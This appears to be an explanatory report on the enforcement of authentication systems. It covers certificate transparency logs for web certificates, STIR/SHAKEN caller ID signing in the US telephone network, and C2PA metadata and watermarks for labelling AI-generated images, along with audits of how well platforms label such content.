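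The mild penalty didn't get every issuer to comply. From January 2015 to July 2018, Verizon's certificate business issued 8,556 extended-validation certificates that appear in the logs, and only six had embedded timestamps. Stark and colleagues suggest that few Chrome users visited the sites, and they cite research in which people often didn't notice when the display was missing.

Symantec let customers strip the full name from the copy of a certificate that went to the logs, because some organisations don't want to reveal the names of internal servers. During the Symantec stage, several popular public websites chose this option by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting timestamps. Logging failures made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in the week ending 9 September 2016, then fell to 0.3% by mid-October as sites fixed them. If every authority had faced the requirement at once, many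 such mistakes could have happened at the same time.

Google planned to start the last stage in October 2017 but postponed it by six months to give other browsers time to add support and businesses time to plan for their internal servers.

A whitelist covering every certificate on the web was impractical, so Google exempted certificates by issue date instead. Those issued before May 2018 stayed exempt until they expired, so the exemption would end on its own. This rule was weaker than the whitelist, which contained only certificates that were already public. An exempt older certificate might not be public, and a dishonest authority could backdate a new one to qualify.

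### What Stark and colleagues measured

Stark and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, studied how many sites complied and how much broke. They used Chrome's usage statistics from real connections, certificates that Google's crawler recorded from about two million websites, and certificate error reports from users who had opted in. They also read 75 discussions of logging errors on Chrome's help forum.

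In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of secure connections complied with Chrome's policy. At the time, Chrome would have penalised non-compliance on only 15% of connections, so about three-quarters of the complying connections used certificates that didn't yet have to comply.

A few companies accounted for much of the compliance. Among the 10,000 most popular sites, 54% of those with a valid certificate complied. Cloudflare accounted for 42.4% of the complying sites because it logged every certificate it served, whether or not a browser required it. Authorities owned by Symantec accounted for 26.8%, and GlobalSign, which had started embedding timestamps in all its certificates ahead of the 2018 deadline, accounted for another 10.3%. Stark and colleagues doubt that the system would have spread as widely without the support of large companies such as Google and Cloudflare.

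By the week ending 2 September 2018, Chrome required compliance on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. The failures therefore affected roughly one in 500 of all connections. Eight of the ten websites that caused the most logging errors that week belonged to governments, and none of the ten had any timestamps.

Users clicked through 49.0% of these warnings, compared with 28.2% of all certificate warnings that Chrome lets users bypass. In July, users had clicked through only 4.9% of warnings about phishing and malware. In 19% of the forum discussions, someone mentioned that the site worked in another browser, and some people had switched.

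The forum is a small, self-selected sample, and many of the posts resulted from a 2016 bug that made old versions of Chrome reject correctly logged certificates. But the posts illustrate a real problem. A user who responds to a warning by opening another browser is no safer if that browser doesn't check for timestamps. A browser that enforces the rule before its competitors also risks losing users to them. Gmail was in a stronger position because bulk senders had to go through it to reach its users.

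### Why browsers want several timestamps

A timestamp is only the log operator's promise to publish a certificate. An operator working with an attacker could sign a timestamp for a false certificate and then leave it out of the log. The browser would accept the certificate, and the bank would never see it.

Chrome therefore requires timestamps from more than one log. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate with embedded timestamps needs two if it lasts up to 180 days and three if it lasts longer, and at least two must come from different operators. Unlike adding links to a chain, adding operators makes failure less likely, because a single honest operator is enough to make the certificate public. If an attacker has a 1% chance of corrupting each operator, independently of the others, the chance of corrupting two particular operators is one in 10,000.

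Extra timestamps also help when a log fails through carelessness or bad luck. In February 2017, a log run by the security company Venafi published two inconsistent versions of its contents after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected this, and Chrome stopped accepting new timestamps from the log. A certificate that already had a timestamp from that log could remain valid if it also had timestamps from other logs in good standing.

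Using two logs can still be too few if every site uses the same two. Stark and colleagues calculated that if Chrome had disqualified a particular Google log and a particular Symantec log in February 2018, 458 of the 10,000 most popular sites, or 12% of the complying sites on that list, would have needed new timestamps or certificates.

Chrome originally required one timestamp to come from a log run by Google, so an attacker would have had to corrupt Google or one of its logs. Google dropped this rule in 2022, with Chrome 100. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* explains that a new kind of audit had made the rule less necessary.

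*Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020) describes the audit, in which Chrome sends Google a random sample of timestamps from users who have agreed to share security data. Google then checks whether the certificates are in the logs. A browser could ask each log directly to prove that it had published a certificate, but those requests would reveal which sites the user visits. An attacker who targets only a few people may escape the sample, and one who controls a victim's network can block the report, so the audit is better at catching large attacks and honest mistakes.

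### Enforcement up to 2026

Other browsers followed Chrome over several years. Apple's requirement applies to certificates issued from 15 October 2018, according to DigiCert (2018), a large certificate authority. Firefox took much longer, partly because its early version of the check slowed the browser down. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced desktop enforcement in February 2025, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) reports that enforcement reached Android phones with version 145. When asked, Keeler largely agreed with earlier criticism within Mozilla that the system was too complicated for the protection it gave, but still considered it useful.

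Microsoft's Edge browser also rejects certificates that fail the check. Many other programs rely on Windows to verify certificates, but Windows is further behind. Microsoft (2024) planned to introduce the check in audit mode, and Microsoft (2025) was still testing it by recording the results without blocking anything, as an email domain does with a policy of "none". After testing ends, each program will still have to opt in.

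Chrome deliberately stops checking certificates for log timestamps if it hasn't received a fresh list of recognised logs for 70 days. The list changes over time, and a browser using an old copy would reject good certificates with timestamps from new logs.

Some apps made by other companies copied the check without keeping up with such changes. Google's *Certificate Transparency* offers their developers, as a last resort, two fake logs that publish nothing and whose private keys anyone can download. An app that accepts timestamps from these logs will keep working, but its check no longer proves that anyone has logged the certificate. DigiCert reports that Google couldn't identify all the affected developers and so planned to break the apps for up to four hours at a time between July and November 2026 to get their attention.

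Until June 2026, an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules, although Chrome would reject it. DigiCert (2026) says some customers chose unlogged certificates to keep domain names private for branding or security reasons. From 15 June 2026, Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires authorities in Chrome's root store to submit every precertificate to at least one log before they issue the certificate. DigiCert removed its logging opt-out two weeks before the deadline and told customers who need secrecy to use private certificates, which browsers don't trust by default.

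The logs have also become expensive. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. Its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, and few organisations are willing to pay that much for a public service. Let's Encrypt has replaced them with *static* logs, which store entries in ordinary files that are cheap to copy and serve. A static log also adds a certificate before it returns the timestamp, so an operator can't miss the deadline for adding it, which has been a common failure.

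Authorities submit certificates to static logs the same way as before, but monitoring services need new software to read these logs. For a while, Chrome required at least one timestamp from an old-style log, partly so that monitors that hadn't switched could still see every certificate. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this rule because many major monitors had switched, and Chrome's current policy doesn't include it. In *Static Certificate Transparency*, MerkleMap calls static logs a step backward and announces that its monitoring service won't support them. Anyone who relies on that service will miss certificates that appear only in static logs.

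The transition also showed that when the work is left to authorities, their mistakes can break their customers' websites. In December 2025, Ayer found that 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all major browsers rejected. Many of the authorities had used logs that were not yet ready in every browser. Google had added two of its own logs to Chrome's list 40 days late because someone set a timer wrongly, and two of DigiCert's logs were missing from Apple's list. Authorities could have avoided these logs by checking both lists. The customers had done nothing wrong, and many probably didn't know why their sites had stopped working.

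### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

By 2025 all the major browsers required public logging, at least on desktop computers. That September, it emerged that an authority had spent a year and a half issuing unauthorised certificates for one of the internet's best-known addresses, and that the certificates had been in the public logs the whole time.

The address, 1.1.1.1, belongs to a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Someone who impersonated the service could see which sites a person was looking for and send that person to the wrong servers. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for the address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina told Cloudflare that they were for internal testing and someone had entered the wrong address.

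| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it about half an hour later |
| 24 May 2025 | Fina issues the oldest of three certificates that are still valid in September |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth certificate |
| 1 September 2025 | Someone posts about the certificates on Hacker News, a technology forum |
| 2 and 3 September | Cloudflare receives two private reports and misjudges both |
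| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team sees a report on a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft tells Cloudflare that it is blocking the certificates |
| 4 September, 06:13 to 06:33 | Fina revokes the last three |

The potential damage was limited because few root stores included Fina. Microsoft's root store and an EU list of trusted providers included it, but the root stores of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not. In the discussion following *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a Mozilla representative confirmed that Firefox had never trusted Fina. An attacker would have needed one of the private keys, a victim whose software trusted Fina and a way to intercept the victim's traffic. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had used the certificates in an attack, though it couldn't rule out interception close to a victim. Fina said it had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare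 could not verify this.

Cloudflare should have been among the first to notice. It runs certificate logs and offers customers a service that alerts them to new certificates for their domains. But the service didn't send alerts for certificates that name an IP address. Cloudflare's many legitimate certificates also set off more alerts than its staff could review by hand, so it hadn't turned alerts on for all its own domains. The 99.5% compliance that Stark and colleagues measured in Chrome is therefore weak evidence of how often anyone would notice a false certificate.

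Reading a log has an advantage over most links in a chain because one attentive reader is enough. After Zhang's report, other people quickly found a suspicious Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others with malformed names. Outsiders could recognise these as mistakes because the addresses were famous or the names were obviously wrong. If an authority issued a false certificate for a small shop, probably only the shop could tell, and it is much less likely than Cloudflare to be watching the logs.

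The discovery also depended on Fina's decision to log the certificates. Most programs that look up website addresses don't check for timestamps, so unlogged certificates would still have worked in the programs that trusted Fina. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one" and urged root stores that include Fina to require logging. Chrome's June 2026 rule doesn't cover Fina, because it applies only to authorities that Chrome trusts. Microsoft, which did trust Fina, was still planning its own list of approved logs in March 2026 (Goodley, 2026, *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation*).

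## Caller ID authentication in the United States telephone network

Much as with email, the caller's side supplies the number on the recipient's screen, and for most of the telephone's history nobody checked it. Some callers have innocent reasons to display a different number; a business, for example, may show its main line on every outgoing call. Fraudsters do the same to make automated calls (*robocalls*) appear to come from a bank or a neighbour. In *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, cites an estimate that wasted time, nuisance and fraud cost the economy $13.5 billion in 2020.

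Mailbox providers and browser makers chose when to enforce authentication, but Congress required it of telephone companies. In December 2019 it passed a law requiring the FCC to make them authenticate caller ID on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave small companies until 2023, but later changed this to 2022 for those that sell service over other companies' connections, because it considered them a likely source of illegal robocalls. The required system is *STIR/SHAKEN*, named after the two sets of standards behind it.

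### How carriers sign a call

Suppose a dental clinic calls Bob to remind him of an appointment, and every company that handles the call uses internet technology. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a later notice in the same proceeding, describes the usual sequence:

1. The clinic's carrier creates a small token that contains the clinic's number and a grade for how much the carrier knows about the caller. It signs the token and puts it in the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the public key that others need to check it.
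2. Any carriers in the middle pass the message on.
3. Bob's carrier fetches the key and verifies the token. Its software can then use the result when it decides whether to block the call or label it as spam.

The grade, called an attestation, has three levels. An A means the carrier vouches that it knows its customer and that the customer may use the number. A B means the carrier knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. A C means the carrier vouches for neither and only records that the call entered its network. A carrier that receives a call from another carrier can give only a C.

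As with websites, the signature depends on a certificate. An industry body called the Governance Authority decides which carriers qualify for one, and 11 approved organisations issue them. Certificates expire, so a carrier has to keep showing that it qualifies.

### Where the signature disappears

Parts of the US network still use *time-division multiplexing*, an older technology in which calls share a line by taking turns in very short time slots. Set-up messages on these links lack the internet header that holds the token. Suppose the clinic's call has to cross one of these links.

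| Stage | Type of link | What happens to the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's carrier to a long-distance carrier | Internet | It arrives intact, with an A |
| Long-distance carrier to a regional carrier | Older | The number crosses, but the signature doesn't |
| Regional carrier to Bob's carrier | Internet | The regional carrier writes a new set-up message, with the number but no signature |

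The clinic's carrier signed the call, and Bob's carrier was ready to check the signature. The carriers between them may not have broken any rule either. The 2019 law exempts older networks until a suitable way to authenticate calls on them is available. Until then, their owners must either upgrade or take part in the industry's work on a solution. The FCC requires an intermediary to sign an unsigned call only if it received the call directly from the originating carrier, and the regional carrier did not.

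Bob's carrier now cannot tell the clinic's call from a fraudster's unsigned call that displays the clinic's number, so it may label the clinic's call as spam or block it.

### How many calls arrive signed

Since April 2021, TransNexus, a company that sells call authentication and robocall prevention software, has published monthly statistics on calls that its customers receive from other carriers.

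| Month | Calls that arrive signed | Calls that arrive with an A |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 49% | |
| September 2025 | 38% | 25.7% |
| February 2026 | 44.5% | 28.4% |
| June 2026 | 48.8% | 30.8% |
| July 2026 | 54.3% | 33.7% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% |

TransNexus gave the FCC the totals for the first two months. The 2026 figures come from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* and its posts for June, July and August. The August total is the highest in the series, but almost half of the calls arrived unsigned, more than five years after the original deadline.

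The trend is less certain than it looks in the table. The customers who supply the data aren't a random sample of US carriers, and the group has changed. TransNexus' data came from "well over a hundred" carriers in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* and from "hundreds" by June 2026. Some of the increase could come from new customers who happen to receive more signed calls. TransNexus didn't explain the jump of 5.5 percentage points in July. The A, B and C shares for August also add up to only 47.5%, which leaves about seven points of signed calls without a stated grade.

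The figures also don't distinguish calls that lost their signature from calls that never had one. In 2025 the FCC used an earlier TransNexus figure to suggest that "as many as" 57.2% of calls that may have started out signed arrived unsigned. That is an upper limit because it assumes that every originating carrier signed every call.

Data from TNS, which sells robocall detection services to carriers, give a better idea of where the losses occur. TNS (2024) reports that 85% of calls between seven of the largest carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile, were signed in 2023, but only 17% of calls from the largest carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature. The largest carriers originated the calls in both cases and evidently knew how to sign them, so the missing signatures were most likely lost on the way to the smaller carriers or on arrival.

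The gap remained two years later. TNS (2025) reports that 84% of calls between the same seven carriers were signed in the first half of 2025, compared with 21% for a category of calls involving smaller carriers.

Money is part of the reason. A TNS manager says that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" (TNS, 2026). According to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*, rural carriers told the FCC that they support the move to internet technology but can't bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers benefit. As with marks on images, an upgrade partly benefits companies that don't pay for it, here the carriers whose signatures would survive.

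### Whether carriers use the gap on purpose

A carrier that signs illegal robocalls identifies itself in the signature, which helps investigators find it. If the carrier sends the calls over an older link, the signature is lost, but the carrier can still truthfully say that it signed every call.

TransNexus raised this possibility tentatively. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025), it wrote "We wonder if perhaps" some carriers were choosing such routes to "launder their identity". Its wording in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025) was "We suspect that perhaps". ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors, and several other groups were more definite, telling the FCC that scam calls are deliberately sent over older links so that carriers are less likely to block them. Debt collectors have an interest in how the FCC deals with the problem, because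 they make a lot of calls and are harmed when carriers block those calls by mistake. TransNexus also has an interest, because it sells the software that carriers would need.

Carriers may also lose signatures unintentionally. Many use *least-cost routing*, which sends each call along the cheapest available path, and the signature is lost if that path includes an older link. The FCC quotes the accusations, then asks how easily carriers can choose such routes on purpose and how much traffic takes them because of least-cost routing, so it probably lacks good data on either question.

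Better evidence would come from comparing carriers that send calls to the same places at similar prices. If those with many robocalls used older links much more often than the rest, cost would be a poor explanation for the difference. The fall in coverage to 38% isn't enough to show deliberate stripping. Coverage has since risen by almost 17 points without a ban on such routing, so it can change a lot for unknown reasons. Deliberate stripping is plausible because it is hard to detect and would help a dishonest carrier, but its scale is unknown.

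### What an A attestation is worth

Bob's carrier may not learn much from a call's signature, even if the signature arrives intact. TransNexus ranks carriers by the share of their signed calls that it identifies as robocalls. The ten carriers with the highest shares gave an A to 97.4% of the calls they signed in June 2026 and 98.6% in July. In August they gave an A to 71% and a C to 27%, and more than two-thirds of the C calls were robocalls. The ranking uses percentages, so it can include small carriers, and the ten carriers may change from month to month.

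An A on a robocall can be accurate. A company that rents real numbers and uses them for illegal sales calls may deserve an A, because its carrier knows the company and its right to use the numbers. Similarly, the fraudster in the email section passes DMARC with a lookalike domain. In other cases, a carrier may give an A without checking anything. The TransNexus figures show that an A from some carriers is no reason to trust a call, but they don't measure how many of the attestations are false.

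The grades are more useful on average. In August 2026, TransNexus classed 1.6% of calls with an A as robocalls, compared with 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But many more calls have an A. Out of every 10,000 calls, its customers received about 54 robocalls with an A, 22 with a B and 62 with a C. A carrier that blocked every call with a C would stop those 62 robocalls, but it would also block almost 740 other calls and let through the 54 robocalls with an A.

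Part of the problem is that carriers grade their own customers. A carrier earns money from these customers, and a good grade may help their calls get through. If the calls are fraudulent, the people who answer them suffer most of the harm.

Honest carriers can also lack the information they need to grade a call. Many callers buy their service from a reseller that has no network of its own. The carrier that puts the call on the network signs it and knows the reseller, but may know nothing about the caller. The FCC proposes that the reseller choose the grade and the carrier sign the call with it. It notes that this could require a carrier to give a call an A without knowing whether the caller has any right to use the number.

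Low grades can hurt legitimate callers. Convo provides a relay service that lets deaf people make calls through a sign language interpreter. It told the FCC that its carrier planned to give its users' calls a C, and that Convo had no commercially feasible way to prevent this. Another relay company, Sorenson, wants the FCC to require an A for such calls. The FCC asks whether criminals could exploit that rule.

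Signatures do help investigators after a call has been made. An industry group traces suspicious calls back from one carrier to the next. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that the originating carrier had signed the call in about 65% of these traces. The signatures didn't stop those calls, but a signature that is still attached when a call arrives identifies a company that investigators can question.

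### Sending signatures around the older links

The FCC considers a complete move to internet technology the best way to close the gap. In April 2025 it proposed requiring carriers that haven't finished the move either to complete it by a set date or to adopt a method of authenticating calls on their older equipment.

ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, has published three such methods. The *in-band* method sends some of the token's information over the older link along with the call. Each pair of directly connected carriers that uses this method must first agree on how to share the information, and they rely on that agreement instead of a certificate to trust each other.

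The other two methods send the information over an *out-of-band channel*, a route separate from the call's. When the clinic calls Bob, its carrier also publishes the token to an online service. The call crosses the older link without a signature, but a carrier on the other side can retrieve the token from the service. Bob's carrier can then check the clinic's A as if the call had travelled over the internet all the way, provided that the carriers around the older link publish and retrieve the tokens.

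In one version, several online services share tokens, so the two carriers don't have to use the same service. In the other, the carriers at each end of an older link agree on a service. ATIS suggests that the second version may be better for security, but it again depends on every participant, because the token reaches Bob's carrier only if every carrier with an older link in the call's path uses the method. According to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM Proposing Measures to Close the Non-IP Caller ID* (2025), the FCC proposed to accept the in-band method and the version in which the services share tokens.

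Carriers and their trade groups raised several objections, many of them about cost:

- GCI, an Alaskan carrier, said the in-band method "simply will not work in remote Alaska", where many rural exchanges lack the necessary signalling system. It also objected to the burden of making an agreement with every connected carrier.
- USTelecom, a trade group, said the in-band method could require up to four times as many connections between older networks. It also said that the out-of-band method works only when the older link is in the middle of a call, not at either end. TransNexus disputes this.
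- CTIA, which represents wireless carriers, warned that the shared online services would create large security risks, including for customers' call records. ATIS acknowledges that every such service could see carriers' calling patterns.
- NCTA, the cable industry's trade group, argued in an earlier consultation that a requirement of this kind would weaken carriers' incentive to replace their older networks.

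ATIS also reports that some older equipment can't support the in-band method without further development, and that its makers may no longer provide updates. It adds that looking up a token online can take so long that a signed call appears unsigned.

Supporters answered some of these points. NTCA, which represents rural carriers, called it misleading to say that nobody had properly addressed the security concerns, and compared the risks to those of ordinary telephone calls. TransNexus recommended the shared out-of-band method for most carriers that aren't ready to upgrade.

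NCTA's objection is the hardest to settle because it depends on how long carriers will keep their older equipment. A new authentication system for an old network is probably a waste of money if the carrier will replace that network next year, but if replacement takes ten years, Bob could miss many calls from his dentist in the meantime. The FCC tries to accommodate both cases by letting carriers upgrade their networks instead of adding authentication to the old ones, though a small carrier may be unable to afford either.

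The law also creates a circular problem. The FCC can end the exemption for older networks only if an authentication method is "reasonably available", and one sign of availability is that carriers are using the method. But a carrier has little reason to buy a system that works only if others use it too, so it may wait for the FCC to require it. The FCC therefore proposes to consider whether carriers are delaying investment until it is required. In May 2026, the FCC said the matter was still pending.

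### The May 2026 proposals

The FCC adopted its next notice on 20 May 2026. The vote started a public consultation and didn't change the rules. Three of the proposals deal with missing signatures:

- Carriers could no longer intentionally send a call over a link that loses the signature if they are technically able to use one that keeps it. The FCC declined to adopt a similar rule in 2020 because it didn't want to interfere with routing while signing was new.
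- Carriers would have to block unsigned calls that reach them over internet links and display a US-style number, except for emergency and other public safety calls. Carriers that bring calls into the country from abroad would be exempt, but they already have to sign such calls themselves.
- Every intermediary that receives an unsigned call over an older link and passes it on over the internet would have to sign it.

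The routing ban would make the long-distance carrier send the clinic's call over an internet link if it had one. If it didn't, the regional carrier would sign the call after it crossed the older link, and Bob's carrier wouldn't block it.

But the regional carrier could give the call only a C. Like a forwarder's signature on an email, a C would identify a company that passed the call on but wouldn't restore what the original sender had vouched for. The clinic's reminder would arrive with the grade that has the highest share of robocalls. The percentage of signed calls could therefore rise sharply under this rule while Bob's carrier learned little more about who was calling. The FCC expects these signatures to be useful mainly for locating older links, and perhaps for tracing calls. The share of calls that arrive with an A would better measure whether the original information gets through.

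Blocking unsigned internet calls would be a form of failing closed. The FCC thinks this is reasonable because carriers already have to sign calls on their internet networks, so an unsigned call arriving over an internet link probably means someone broke the rules. The FCC can't apply the same reasoning to calls from older links, where even honest callers' calls lose their signatures.

The FCC worries that dishonest carriers would exploit this difference by giving up internet links altogether and handing over all their calls through older equipment, where the blocking rule wouldn't apply. The routing ban might not apply to them either, because a carrier without internet links has no better route to choose. The FCC asks how to deter this and whether the carriers that receive such calls should have to investigate.

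Requiring intermediaries to sign calls would help somewhat, because the company that accepted the calls would have to identify itself in the signature. ZipDX suggested that a carrier accepting an unsigned call also record which company handed it over and whether it came over an older link. Investigators could then find the previous company even if it had signed nothing.

The FCC doesn't appear to have adopted any of these three proposals. Its late July notice, *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), still describes the May measures as proposals. The notice is about a public list in which every voice carrier must describe what it does about robocalls. The list has more than 11,000 entries, and carriers may accept calls directly only from companies on it. By removing a company, the FCC can make the other carriers refuse all its calls, signed or not.

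It used this power on 2 September 2026, when it removed 14 companies and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them (FCC, 2026). Removal works only for companies the FCC has already identified, and they may try to return. The July notice includes proposals to keep them out. In September, the FCC also proposed measuring how effectively each carrier tackles illegal robocalls, as Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance*.

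In November the FCC adopted a new restriction that wasn't among the May proposals. It barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from obtaining US numbers directly, as part of its campaign against robocalls and Chinese cyber espionage, according to *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers* (Mack, 2026).

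## Marks and provenance data on AI-generated content

An image can lose its origin data when a company saves a new copy, much as a phone call loses its signature on an older link. But AI companies can also put a mark in the picture itself that usually survives ordinary copying. OpenAI and Google now use both origin data and these marks. Whether viewers see a label still depends on the platforms, whose performance outside testers have measured several times since October 2025.

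### Signed metadata and watermarks

*Metadata* is information that a file holds alongside the picture, sound or text. AI companies use two metadata formats to label their content as AI-generated. The simpler one is a field called Digital Source Type, defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news media. An AI tool sets this field to a standard value meaning that an algorithm made the image. Ordinary IPTC fields have no digital signature, so anyone with a photo editor can change them.

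The other format is the C2PA manifest, which companies market as *Content Credentials*. A manifest can contain the same IPTC value. It can also record the camera or software, the place and the creator, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes. The signer includes a hash of the picture, so a manifest copied onto a different picture fails the check. If a designer edits the picture in Photoshop, Adobe can add a second manifest containing a hash of the first. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* explains that this makes tampering with the first manifest easy to detect.

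Watermarks go into the content itself. An image generator can embed one by changing the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to see. A language model often has several suitable next words to choose from, and it can watermark text by favouring some of them according to a secret rule. A detector then checks whether the favoured words appear more often than expected by chance, which needs a lot of words to work well. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), written for the European Union, exempts very short texts from watermarking and acknowledges that it may be less reliable for other plain text.

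The two methods need different companies to act:

| Stage | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The AI company obtains a certificate, then writes and signs a manifest | The AI company embeds the pattern |
| Transport | Every company that saves a new copy has to keep the manifest or add to it | Nobody has to act, if the pattern survives the processing |
| Reading | The platform runs free software and decides which signers to trust | The platform needs the matching detector or access to it |
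| Display | The platform shows a label | The platform shows a label |

A watermark therefore doesn't depend on intermediaries, but it is harder to read than a C2PA manifest, which any platform can read, whoever signed it. To check for watermarks, fact-checkers have to upload an image to each AI company's tool in turn (IPTC, 2026). This problem remains even when companies share a technology. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID watermark, but its public checker looks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools.

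A watermark also holds less information than a manifest. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) gives this as a reason to use both, because the manifest provides details and the watermark may remain if the manifest is lost. OpenAI added SynthID to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, and announced in October that it was extending the work to text in the EU. People who want to remove either kind of mark often can.

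### Recovering a lost manifest

A watermark can also lead a verifier back to the full manifest, if someone has kept a copy:

1. An AI company makes an image, signs a manifest and saves a copy of the manifest in an online store under an identifier.
2. The company puts the identifier into the image as a watermark.
3. A platform compresses the image and drops the manifest.
4. A fact-checker's software reads the identifier from the watermark and asks the store for the manifest.
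5. The software checks the manifest's signature and shows the fact-checker where the image came from.

The compressed image no longer matches the hash in the manifest, so the fact-checker relies on the watermark to link the image to the manifest. Microsoft's researchers still put this result in their high-confidence category, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably yet*.

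A *fingerprint*, a short summary of what the image looks like, can replace the watermark. The store computes a fingerprint of the original. The fact-checker's software computes one of the compressed copy and searches the store for the closest match. This works without changing the image, but different images can have similar fingerprints. Microsoft recommends showing possible fingerprint matches only to forensic specialists.

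The store needs an operator, which could be the AI company, a publisher, or an organisation that serves many companies. The operator has to keep the manifests and answer requests for as long as people share the images, which may be longer than the company exists. The verifier also has to know which store to query. The out-of-band methods for telephone calls have a similar design, and they too depend on whoever runs the store and whoever consults it instead of on intermediaries.

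Suppose manifests survive 40% of uploads, and software can recover the manifest for 80% of the images that lose it. Then 88% of the images have a usable manifest. But this assumes that the AI company marked every image when it was generated. If 30% of AI images come from tools that mark nothing, the share falls to about 62%, and better recovery can't raise it above 70%.

### What the platform audits found

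In October 2025, Washington Post reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's video generator Sora on eight platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). All eight removed the video's Content Credentials, so viewers could not inspect them. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use the credentials to label AI video, while Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a much larger test than the single-video one in the same month. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none of the other AI videos.

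Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. They didn't need another firm's cooperation to recognise it, so incentives or poor internal coordination are more likely explanations. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped develop C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance data but sometimes use it only internally. If so, the audit understates how much information reaches the platforms, though not how much reaches their users.

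In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the improvement probably came from Google, which had begun to add C2PA metadata more consistently.

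The outcome depended on the tool, the platform and the device used to upload the file. Because the device mattered, a platform's phone app and website may process the same file differently, and an auditor who tests only one could get a misleading result.

The 61% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in September 2026 is higher than most of these results. The apparent progress since October 2025 is probably real, but it is hard to quantify because they used only 17 files and a different mix of tools and platforms. All of these tests used content from known AI tools. The share of all AI content that gets a label could be much lower, because some tools add no marks and some users remove them.

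### Mismatched formats

Some of the failures in March occurred even though the generator had declared its content as AI-generated and the platform checked for such declarations. IPTC (2026) analysed Indicator's results and found that generators and platforms often used different formats.

| AI tool | How it declares AI content | Instagram | LinkedIn | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C2PA manifest, simpler version | Apparently doesn't look | Recognised | Recognised |
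| Google | C2PA manifest, more complex version | Apparently doesn't look | Recognised | Not recognised |
| Meta AI | Ordinary IPTC field | Recognised on some images | Not recognised | Recognised |

LinkedIn looked for C2PA manifests but not the IPTC field, so it recognised OpenAI's and Google's content but missed Meta's. Pinterest looked for both but could not interpret the version of C2PA that Google used, so it recognised OpenAI's and Meta's content but missed Google's. If the three companies' tools made equal numbers of the test items, this alone would explain why both platforms scored 67%.

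It doesn't fully explain why Instagram labelled only 15 of the 105 images. If a third of them came from Meta AI, Instagram would have labelled about 35 by reading the IPTC field reliably.

Counting C2PA's members does not show how many of them attach provenance data to their AI-generated content. Meta is on the coalition's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company did not seem to add C2PA manifests to content from meta.ai.

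IPTC recommends that AI companies write both formats. If Google had also filled in the ordinary IPTC field, Pinterest could probably have recognised Google's images without changing any software. Platforms could also solve the problem by reading every common format. Either side can therefore close this gap alone, unlike the gap left when an intermediary strips a manifest. However, the ordinary field is unsigned, so someone could get a genuine photograph labelled as AI-generated by changing one value.

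The EU code calls for signed metadata, and IPTC thinks C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description. If Meta replaced the ordinary metadata field with a C2PA manifest, LinkedIn could start recognising Meta's images. Instagram, which Meta owns, would have to start reading C2PA to keep recognising them.

### Content that never carries a mark

An AI company can mark the content from its main app but leave content from its other products unmarked. The Washington Post found in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials, so a developer could build an app that produced unmarked videos. OpenAI later began using SynthID, including on images that developers make through its interface.

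*Open-weight* models are harder to deal with. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with a suitable computer can run a copy. If separate software adds the watermark after the model has made the image, the user can leave that software out. The EU code encourages developers to provide watermarking at the model level, mainly so that companies building products on the model don't have to develop their own.

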